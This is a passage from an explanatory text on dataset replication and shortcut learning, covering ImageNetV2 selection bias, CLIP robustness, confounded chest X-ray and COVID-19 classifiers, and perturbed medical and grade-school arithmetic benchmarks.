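MatchedFrequency was supposed to have the same selection frequencies as the old ImageNet images, so by this measure it should not have been harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that it was, because about ten votes give only a noisy estimate of the share of all workers who would select an image. A high vote count can come from a clear image or from luck. Luck is the more likely explanation when most images in the pool are poor examples of their class, as in raw Flickr results. ImageNet's makers had already filtered their images, so the same vote count there more often means a clear image.

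An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that 90% of all workers would select a clear image and 50% would select a borderline one. Clear images make up 80% of ImageNet but only 20% of the Flickr pool. To match the two sets, researchers take the images from each that exactly eight of ten workers selected. A clear image gets exactly eight votes 19.4% of the time, and a borderline image 4.4% of the time.

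| | ImageNet | Flickr pool |
|---|---|---|
| Clear images with eight votes | 0.8 × 19.4% = 15.5% | 0.2 × 19.4% = 3.9% |
| Borderline images with eight votes | 0.2 × 4.4% = 0.9% | 0.8 × 4.4% = 3.5% |
| Share of the matched images that are clear | 95% | 52% |
| Average true selection frequency | 88% | 71% |

Both groups have an observed selection frequency of exactly 80%, but if new workers voted on them, the average would move to about 88% for the ImageNet group and 71% for the Flickr group. This is regression to the mean, in which each group moves toward the average of the pool it came from. A classifier that gets 85% of clear images and 45% of borderline ones right would score 83% on the ImageNet group and 66% on the Flickr group, a 17-point fall caused entirely by noisy matching. More votes would largely fix the problem, since 99% of the Flickr images that 32 of 40 workers selected would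 be clear.

Engstrom and colleagues derive a general version of this result for a simple model in which selection frequencies follow beta distributions, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The parameters α and β describe the shape of the curve for the unfiltered Flickr pool. With n workers per image, a share n/(n + α + β) of the matched test set has the intended selection frequencies, and the rest is no better than the unfiltered pool. If α and β are both 2, the unfiltered share is 29% with ten workers and 9% with forty.

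Engstrom and colleagues then measured the real selection frequencies again. They showed new workers old and new images mixed together in the same grids, and 40 workers judged each image. The old images averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. Both averages were higher, probably because Engstrom and colleagues paid more and accepted only workers with a good record. The new images, which had seemed slightly easier to recognise than the old ones, turned out to be harder.

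The original votes contained signs of the same bias. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five votes per image instead of ten, the fall in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points. In another check, they matched on five votes per image and held the others back. The selection frequency was 2 to 3 points higher in the votes used for matching than in those held back.

To estimate how much of the fall comes from this bias, they calculated what accuracy would be if the new images had the same true selection frequencies as the old ones. Using the 40 new votes per image directly reduced the average gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. This estimate still has some of the bias, since 40 votes are noisy too. The jackknife, a standard method that estimates bias by leaving out one observation at a time, reduced the gap to 4.6 points. A third method, which fits curves to the unobserved true frequencies,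 gave a gap of 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5.

By the last estimate, about 70% of the fall in accuracy on ImageNet came from the new images being harder to recognise. This supports the explanation Recht and colleagues favoured and weakens the more alarming reading that classifiers lose 11 points or more on equally clear photographs. The corrected slope is 1.01 ± 0.09, so the data no longer show that better models lose less accuracy. A slope of 1 still gives no sign of the diminishing returns that adaptive overfitting would usually produce.

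The remaining 3.6 points could include some adaptive overfitting, a real difference between the two sets of photographs, or more bias. Some workers select more images than others whatever they are shown, and the correction does not account for this. Workers' standards may also have changed over the years. The old images had passed both the original and the later standards, while the new images had passed only the later ones. The correction does not cover CIFAR-10, because Recht and colleagues had not matched those images by workers' votes.

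### CLIP and the question of what counts as new

Researchers still use the new ImageNet test set, known as ImageNetV2. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) includes it among its tests of natural distribution shift, which comes from collecting different real images rather than editing old ones.

OpenAI released CLIP in 2021, having trained it on 400 million images and the text that accompanied them on the internet. CLIP can classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet, which is called zero-shot classification. It compares a photograph with a short text for each class and chooses the best match. Researchers judge such models by their effective robustness, which is how far their accuracy on shifted images exceeds what the line for ordinary models predicts. The ImageNet formula above predicts 66.7% on ImageNetV2 for a model with 78.3% on ImageNet, so a model that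 scored 70% would have an effective robustness of 3.3 points.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP and tested it on seven natural shifts, including ImageNetV2, sketches, artworks and video frames. Zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on these shifts by up to 75%. The researchers then fitted a simple classifier on top of CLIP using ImageNet's training images. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the seven shifts fell slightly. Accuracy fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, which consists of artworks and other renditions, and by 3.8 on ObjectNet, another set of photographs.

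ImageNetV2 was the only one of the seven on which accuracy clearly improved. The researchers attribute this to its collection, which followed ImageNet's so closely that gains specific to ImageNet carry over. The replication is therefore limited as a test, since a habit that helps a model on ImageNet because of how people gathered the photographs will probably help on ImageNetV2 too. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP models had higher effective robustness than ordinary ImageNet models on natural shifts, and higher accuracy too, except on ImageNetV2. According to *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet were less robust than zero-shot ones but kept a significant part of their robustness.

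The advantage seems to come mainly from the training data. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) trained CLIP-style models on ImageNet photographs with their original captions. These models were about as robust as ordinary classifiers trained on the same photographs, and much less robust than OpenAI's, so learning from text was not enough to produce the advantage. The design of the network may also matter. *CLIMP* (2026) replaced the transformer that CLIP usually uses for images with another type of network, called Mamba. The two Mamba versions led on ImageNetV2 by 3.1 and 2.6 points. On one of the other four tests, they also beat a CLIP model trained on 167 times as much data, although a transformer did best on two of the four.

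If the training data is what matters, CLIP may do well on sketches simply because it was trained on many of them. An ImageNet model was trained on almost none, so the same test set is a large shift for that model but a small one for CLIP.

The simplest version of this objection is that CLIP's training data contains copies of the test images. CLIP's developers searched for copies in 35 test datasets. The median overlap was 2.2%, and the largest gain in accuracy they could trace to the copies was 0.6 points. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed the training images that were more similar to the test images than ImageNet's training images were. Models trained on the rest lost little accuracy and were still far more robust than models trained on ImageNet.

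The training data still contained many sketches and paintings that were not similar to any particular test image. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) estimated that at least 7.9% of a web collection of 200 million images were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training images. They trained one CLIP model on 57 million images from the collection that were almost certainly photographs, and another on 57 million random images from it. They then compared the models on test sets that they had cleaned of misfiled images, with the following results.

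| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in its training data, the model lost more than half of its accuracy on them. The objection therefore holds for sketches and paintings, but not for photographs. Across ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because ImageNet models get them wrong), the photographs-only model had about the same effective robustness as models trained on the full mixture.

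Some of the benefit of varied data is real generalisation. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained small CLIP models on controlled mixtures of styles. When the training data was almost entirely photographs, accuracy on sketches was 19.5%. Adding clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches, raised it to 30.1%. Adding sketches of the tested classes as well raised it to 44.3%, so the other styles accounted for a little under half of the total gain. They did not help with very simple line doodles, on which the models did badly whatever the mixture.

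In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tried to make images unlike anything on the web. An older test, ImageNet-C, adds noise, blur and similar faults to ImageNet photographs, but web collections are full of noisy and blurred pictures. LAION-C uses six stranger distortions. One replaces each small tile of a photograph with a different picture of a similar colour, and another rebuilds the photograph from bent vertical lines. By a standard measure of distance between image collections, these images were about 70 units from a large web dataset, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C. Nobody can inspect every training image, so this is indirect evidence that the distortions are new to web-trained models.

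Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on sorting these images into 16 broad classes such as bird, boat and chair. Nineteen people did the same task in a laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to look at each image. Models with similar scores on ImageNet-C often had very different scores on the new images, and the best models matched or beat the best people. The best models can therefore cope with some distortions they are unlikely to have met in training. The comparison is not evidence that they see as reliably as people in ordinary conditions, because the distortions were meant to be hard for people too, and at the highest intensity some distortions reduced people to guessing.

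## Medical scans and medical exam questions

Each hospital has its own scanners, mix of patients and way of marking chest X-rays, so a diagnostic system faces a distribution shift whenever a second hospital adopts it. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) measured how well a network trained at one hospital detects pneumonia at another.

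### Pneumonia X-rays from three hospital systems

The researchers used 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained the same kind of neural network on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and used the Indiana X-rays only for testing.

Their main measure was AUC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it, with ties counted as half. Accuracy would be a poor measure because only about 1% of the NIH and Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so a system that never reported it would be about 99% accurate on them.

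| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at NIH and Mount Sinai each did worse at the other hospital. Both also scored a little lower in Indiana, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so those drops could be due to chance. Some of the drop between NIH and Mount Sinai may come from the labels, which a separate program for each hospital assigned from the radiologists' reports. Mount Sinai's program labeled a case positive even when the radiologist had only raised pneumonia as a possibility.

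Training on data from both hospitals hardly changed how well the network ranked patients within either one (0.805 and 0.733), yet it scored much higher, 0.931, on the combined test set.

### How the hospital became a cue

Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of NIH's, so knowing the hospital is nearly enough to do well on the combined set. About 92% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, but only 20% of those without it did. Suppose a rule ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. Given a random pair of X-rays, one with pneumonia and one without, it ranks them correctly 73% of the time (0.92 × 0.80). In another 25% of pairs, both X-rays come from the same hospital, which is a tie and counts as half. The AUC is therefore 0.73 + 0.25/2, or about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tested such a rule, which used no images, and got 0.861.

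The same arithmetic accounts for the 0.931. A system that always ranks Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients, and ranks patients within each hospital as well as the jointly trained network did, would have an AUC of about 0.93. Telling the hospitals apart can therefore account for all of the extra points.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital where an X-ray was taken. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 X-rays from NIH and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. Among other things, it used the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem, because other parts of the image also identified the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

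To test whether differing disease rates cause the problem, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients each, with half the patients from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every set, but the share of cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
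| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the hospital carried no information, and the scores at the familiar hospitals and Indiana were similar. As the rates diverged, the score at the familiar hospitals rose and the gap to Indiana widened. This is better evidence than the first comparison because the researchers changed only the rates. It is less certain that performance at Indiana got worse as the rates diverged, because each score there could be off by about 0.09.

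A doctor who moved to a hospital with more pneumonia would be right to suspect it more often. But a hospital's disease rate can't help decide which patients in a ward have the disease, which is what the doctors there need to know. The rate also has no value at a hospital the network has never seen. The 0.931 isn't evidence that pooling data is harmful. The jointly trained network had the highest score of the three in Indiana, though with so few cases its lead could be luck.

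The same problem can arise when a system is trained and used at a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so the scanner could also serve as a cue for pneumonia.

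### COVID-19 classifiers

In the first months of the pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of the teams had taken all their positive images from one collection and all their negative images from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis perfectly. Joseph Janizek, who helped examine these systems, calls this "worst-case confounding" in an article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021). He explains that it lets a system recognise datasets instead of disease.

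DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt this set-up with 408 positive X-rays gathered from journal figures and websites and 112,120 negative X-rays from NIH. They also assembled a second dataset that they expected to contain fewer shortcuts, with positive and negative images both from the Valencia region of Spain. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both.

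The networks reached AUCs above 0.99 on new images from the dataset they were trained on. On the other dataset, DeGrave and colleagues measured AUCs of 0.70 to 0.76, so the networks' advantage over guessing, which gives an AUC of 0.5, fell by roughly half. Training on the Spanish data did not prevent this drop. Its negative images came from a single hospital and its positive images from several, and the two collections dated from different periods.

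DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations for the loss in performance. Simpler networks lost as much performance. The task might also have changed, since journals tend to print X-rays with visible signs of disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests that can be positive when the lungs look normal. But the loss remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

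They then looked for the image features the networks relied on. Saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of an image affects the output, sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, arrows that journals had printed on the figures, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. As a second method, they trained other networks to make negative images look positive and positive images look negative. These networks altered the lungs in medically sensible ways, but they also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders.

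Saliency maps can be misleading, so DeGrave and colleagues edited some images directly. In one pair, they swapped the left-right markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. They report that the network's estimate of the probability that the negative patient had COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. The estimate for the positive patient fell, but stayed near 99%. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. This shows that the marker mattered for these two images, but the positive patient's result suggests that other features were enough for a positive diagnosis without the original marker.

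Testing at another hospital doesn't catch every shortcut. The networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, so these cues may also raise scores at a new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that signs of disease account for only a minority of the networks' performance. Zech and colleagues give a similar example for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors treat it with a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube. Such a network would score well on stored X-rays from almost any hospital but miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

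These COVID-19 systems probably did little direct harm. Alex DeGrave told the Allen School that their clinical use was most likely rare or nonexistent, partly because doctors had a laboratory test. The systems mainly wasted effort. A year into the pandemic, a review found a lack of clinically viable models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason for that lack.

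Better data collection seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a search for two cues, image sharpness and contrast, in four COVID-19 datasets. Both cues predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, but neither did in the three datasets that medical professionals had curated.

Networks have been compared with doctors on this task, but the comparisons can't show which features a network uses. In *An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence based on chest radiographs*, a network outperformed radiologists. It flagged 17 of 38 X-rays that came from patients who had tested positive but that the original radiologist had called normal. It may have detected early disease that people miss, or it may have used something other than the lungs.

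Some systems transfer well to new hospitals. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviewed six studies published between 2022 and 2025. One system that told COVID-19 from influenza and healthy lungs on CT scans had an AUC of 0.91 on familiar data and 0.90 on data from elsewhere. A prostate cancer system's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.91, and a system for classifying bone metastases lost about one point of accuracy. Six studies are too few to show whether these results are typical.

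### Exam questions without their images

General-purpose models now do very well on medical exams. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's national medical examination. All but Gemini did significantly worse on the questions with images.

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested how much such models depend on the images. They took multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), each pairing a short patient description with one or more pictures, and ran them with and without the pictures. They then repeated this on 175 NEJM questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer from the text alone. Many of these asked only "What is the diagnosis?" and listed five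 diseases, so guessing would score 20%.

| Model | JAMA: with → without images | NEJM: with → without images | 175 image-dependent questions: with → without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6% → 82.9% | 80.9% → 67.6% | 66.3% → 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8% → 74.9% | 80.0% → 65.0% | 67.4% → 37.1% |
| o3 | 84.8% → 82.7% | 80.9% → 67.0% | 61.7% → 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 80.5% → 78.4% | 75.9% → 66.5% | 58.9% → 33.7% |
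| GPT-4o | 69.9% → 68.9% | 66.9% → 37.3% | 46.3% → 3.4% |

The small falls on JAMA reflect the benchmark more than the models. Clinicians who rated the benchmarks for Gu and colleagues judged most JAMA questions solvable from the text. Diagnosing a patient from a written history is a legitimate part of medicine, but questions that can be answered this way make JAMA scores weak evidence that a model can read medical images.

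Luck can't plausibly explain GPT-5's score on the 175 selected questions. It got 66 right without the images, when guessing would give about 35. Gu and colleagues suggest that the models had picked up patterns in the answer options or memorised published questions. Medical knowledge might also help, since some diseases are more common than others and some make better pictures for a quiz.

In another test, they replaced the wrong options, one at a time, with options from unrelated questions. Without images, GPT-5's accuracy fell steadily to 20% once all four were replaced. If the model had been favouring diseases that are generally likely to be correct, unrelated alternatives should not have removed its whole advantage over guessing. The result suggests that it relied instead on a pattern within the original set of options, or on recall of that set. With images, the same replacements raised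 GPT-5's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9%, because the wrong answers no longer fit the image at all.

Shuffling the answer options gave weaker evidence. Without images, GPT-5's score dropped from 37.7% to 32.0%, which Gu and colleagues attribute to reliance on the position of the answers. With images, its score rose from 66.3% to 70.9%, which they attribute largely to random variation. Chance could explain either change, since each amounts to ten questions or fewer out of 175. Without images, o4-mini's score did not change.

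As with the options-only tests of text benchmarks, a score above chance without the image does not prove that a model ignores the image when it has one. All five models in the table did much better on the 175 questions when they were given the images.

This test compares the models with random guessing. Comparing them with doctors who get the same questions without the pictures would be more useful, because an experienced doctor might also beat 20%. Every prompt told the model to reply only with one of the options, so guessing followed the instructions. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it often refused to answer despite this instruction. In a clinic, refusing would be right, and a confident diagnosis from a missing scan would be dangerous whether it came from a shortcut or from sound knowledge of disease rates. Some models also justified their answers by describing features of images they had not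 received.

### Swapped images

For 40 NEJM questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%, o3's from 76.7% to 52.5% and o4-mini's from 71.7% to 37.5%. GPT-4o's rose slightly, from 36.7% to 41.7%. Gu and colleagues interpreted the drops as a sign that models had learned to associate particular images with particular answers.

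The results support a milder conclusion. If the stronger models had ignored the pictures, they would have kept their old answers, which were now wrong, and scored far below 50%. GPT-5 chose the new correct answer about half the time, so it was often using the image. The new pictures came from a web search, and Gu and colleagues accept that some may have been harder to read than the originals. In one example, they replaced a picture of Chiari malformation, a defect at the base of the skull, with one of a cerebral aneurysm. All five models answered "Paget disease" rather than the original answer, so memory of the old question can't explain that error. Ratings from doctors who had seen only the new pictures would show how much of the fall in scores came from harder pictures.

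Results on a more practical task give stronger reason for caution. GPT-5 beat GPT-4o on all five question-answering benchmarks that Gu and colleagues list, by 17 points on JAMA, but GPT-4o scored higher on all five measures of chest X-ray report writing. Differences in style may partly explain this, since some of these measures give higher scores to wording that resembles the radiologist's own report. But GPT-4o was also slightly ahead on the measure that compares the clinical findings and relations in a report.

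### When the right answer is "none of the other answers"

Text-only medical questions can contain shortcuts too. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues took 100 questions from MedQA, a widely used set of medical exam questions, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice. Six models answered both versions, reasoning step by step.

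| Model | Original questions | Changed questions | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | 85.3% to 92.6% | 48.5% to 61.8% | 26.5 to 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The study's text and its table assign the three middle results to different models, so only their range is safe to report.

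Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both versions, because the patient and the medicine are the same. The falls are too large to be chance, but the argument holds only if the two versions are equally hard. In the original version, a model only has to pick the best option, which it can do even if it is unsure how good that option is. In the changed version, it must be confident enough to reject every treatment or diagnosis offered. Medical questions often have a second-best answer that looks acceptable once the best one is gone. The clinician who checked the 100 questions removed 32, presumably for reasons like this.

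People may find the changed questions harder too, but the study had no human participants, so it can't show how much a medical student's score would fall. It also didn't test replacing a wrong option with "None of the other answers", which would show whether models avoid that phrase in general. Avoiding it would be a shortcut, since exam writers seldom make it the right answer, but it would be a test-taking habit rather than a failure of medical reasoning.

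The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which were trained to write out a long chain of steps before answering, lost the least accuracy. This fits the idea that checking each option helps when the familiar answer is missing. The size of their advantage is uncertain because the test had only 68 questions, and both models date from early 2025 or before.

*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) tested newer models by changing the wording of cases instead of the answer options. It added distractions, such as emotional language or contradictions, to cases given to GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. Emotional language lowered GPT-5's score on the study's index by 39%, the largest fall among the four. In 5 of 40 cases with a contradiction, GPT-5 abandoned a correct judgement that the other three kept. When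 asked which problem was most urgent, all four did equally well, and the rewriting changed only about 5% of their answers.

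## Grade-school arithmetic with new questions, new numbers and irrelevant clauses

Arithmetic word problems are easier to alter than medical cases, because a program can recompute the answer when someone changes the numbers. Most researchers who alter them start from GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021. Its 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In one problem, Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the question is how many she sold altogether. She sold 48/2 = 24 in May, so the answer is 48 + 24 = 72.

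By June 2024, the best models scored over 95%, but the test had been public for three years, so contamination could account for part of their scores.

### New problems of the same kind

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did for GSM8K roughly what Recht and colleagues had done for ImageNet. The data company Scale AI had people write new problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve, then wrote a new problem that took that many steps. In one new problem, Lee buys 6 shares at $40 each and wants a total profit of $24, so he must sell each share for $40 + $24/6 = $44.

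Other workers then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the problem if their answer differed from the intended one. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this check and 1,375 passed a further audit. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers than GSM8K's, which can make them harder for language models, so the team removed another 170 to make the answer sizes match. The remaining 1,205 form GSM1k.

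The team also checked whether people found the new problems different or harder. Nineteen people, shown sets of four old problems and one new one, picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Fourteen others solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes. These results give no sign that the new problems are harder, though with so few people the team could have missed a modest difference in difficulty.

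The models whose scores fell most did about 8 points worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K. For a model with 85% accuracy, chance alone could produce a difference of about 3 points between tests of these sizes, so the largest falls are real, but a fall of one or two points could be chance. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems. The GPT, Gemini and Claude models showed little or no fall, and some Claude models did better on GSM1k. Zhang and colleagues also tested lesser-known models from near the top of a public leaderboard, and many of these did much worse on GSM1k, which adaptive overfitting to the leaderboard would explain.

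### Looking for signs of memorisation

To test whether contamination caused the falls, Zhang and colleagues measured how predictable each model found the text of GSM8K. A language model gives a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) based on the tokens before it. A model that has memorised a text gives its tokens high probabilities. The measure is the average log-likelihood per character,

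(1/c) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, ..., xᵢ₋₁)

where xᵢ is the i-th token and c is the number of characters. Dividing by characters makes models comparable even if they split text into tokens differently.

Models that assigned higher probability to GSM8K problems tended to lose more accuracy on GSM1k. The rank correlation was a modest 0.36, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two orderings agree perfectly. Several models don't fit the pattern. Mixtral-8x22b assigned GSM8K problems the lowest probability of all the models and its instruction-tuned version assigned them the highest, yet the two overfitted by similar amounts. The Llemma models assigned them very high probability but lost almost no accuracy. Their developers had searched the training data and found a few GSM8K problems in it.

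One of the most overfitted models, a version of Mistral trained for maths, predicted the test's text fairly poorly. Its developers had used a second network to grade the steps of its solutions during training, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that information about GSM8K's solutions reached the model through this network. They also suggest that some developers collected training data similar to the benchmark or chose the final version of a model by its benchmark score. Either practice could raise a GSM8K score even if the questions themselves had not leaked.

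Overfitted models could still do arithmetic. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved over half of them, about as many as Llama2-70B, which is more than 25 times its size. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of overfitting. Mistral probably didn't remove GSM8K from only its largest model's training data, so Zhang and colleagues think a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the test.

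### The same problems with new names and numbers

Unlike GSM1k, which has entirely new problems, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) changed the details of existing ones. The researchers, most of them at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates and had a program fill each one with 50 sets of names and numbers. This gave 50 test sets, each with one version of each of the 100 problems.

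One template comes from a problem about a child's toys. The child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62. The tube held 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14 balls. The last column below shows an invented version that fits the template.

| Quantity | Original | Range in the template | A possible version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building blocks (x) | 31 | 5 to 100 | 45 |
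| Stuffed animals (y) | 8 | 5 to 100 | 60 |
| Stacking rings (z) | 9 | 5 to 100 | 30 |
| All toys (total) | 62 | 100 to 500 | 235 |
| Bouncy balls (total − x − y − z) | 14 | 85 to 200 | 100 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, mostly small ones with weights that anyone can download. They also made harder versions of the questions by adding clauses that change the answer, and a set called GSM-NoOp by adding clauses that should not change it. The scores of eight models show the range of results.

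| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Also two more clauses | Also an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B (instruction-tuned) | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
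| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Most models did somewhat worse when the names and numbers were changed, but GPT-4o's drop was negligible. Changing only the names left average scores close to the originals, while changing the numbers lowered them more. The gap between a model's best and worst scores on different sets of questions was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini.

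Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that a system that understood the problems would not behave this way, since every version needs the same reasoning. They suggest that the models match each problem to similar ones from their training data and imitate the steps. They also mention contamination as a possible reason for the lower averages.

### How much variation chance would produce

At 85% accuracy, a score on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3.6 points. The highest and lowest of 50 random draws from a normal distribution are typically about 4.5 standard deviations apart, so scores on 50 such sets would span about 16 points if each question were drawn independently. The reported spans of about 12 and 15 points are no larger than this.

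The 16 points are really an upper bound, because every set uses the same 100 templates. Let p_t be the chance that a model solves a random version of template t, and let p be the average of these chances. If the versions vary independently, the variance of the score is

[p(1 − p) − Var(p_t)] / 100

where Var(p_t) measures how much the templates differ in difficulty. The independent-draws calculation leaves this term out. Suppose a model always solves 70 of the templates and solves the other 30 half the time. Its average is 85%, but only the 30 uncertain templates contribute to the variation, so the standard deviation is 2.7 points and the 50 sets span about 12.

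Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) made the same basic point in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in the blog track of the ICLR machine-learning conference. They call the variation unsurprising because a model that sets up every problem correctly can still make arithmetic mistakes, as people do.

Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper that this criticism starts from the wrong idea of reasoning. In their view, someone should solve either every version of a grade-school problem or none, depending on whether they understand it, so the score should hardly vary. To rule out arithmetic slips, they looked at problems where only the names had changed, and Gemma2-9B still failed some new versions of problems it had solved before.

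The spread in scores doesn't show that the models are less consistent than we'd expect from chance, but any spread means that a model solves some versions of a problem and fails others. Whether this counts against the model's reasoning depends on how often a careful person would do the same. Mirzadeh and colleagues believe that people would almost never get problems this easy wrong, but they didn't test this on people.

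### Whether the average score really fell

The two teams also disagree about the fall in the averages. GPT-4o-mini scored 95.0% on the original problems and averaged 91.7% on the new ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the first number as exact and tested whether the 50 new scores differed from it. Those scores had a standard deviation of 2.0 points, so their average has a standard error of only about 0.3, and a gap of 3.3 points looks very large. But the 95.0% comes from just 100 questions and has a standard error of 2.2 points, which makes the gap unremarkable.

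Ivanova and colleagues allowed for the uncertainty in both scores and found no significant difference for 21 of the 25 models. Three did worse on the new problems (Gemma-7b, Phi-2 and an early Mistral model), and Llama3-8B did better. The results for Gemma-7b and Llama3-8B are doubtful because the original table lists the same score on the new problems for the basic and instruction-tuned versions of each model (25.6% for Gemma-7b and 74.6% for Llama3-8B). The paired versions had different scores on the original problems, so the repeated numbers may be copying errors.

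The models still tended to do worse as a group. Ivanova and colleagues took the largest model from each of seven families and found a fall that would occur by chance about 5% of the time. With the smallest model from each family, the figure was about 8%. They call this weak evidence of a real decline. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under these assumptions, but don't think further statistical testing adds much to their main argument.

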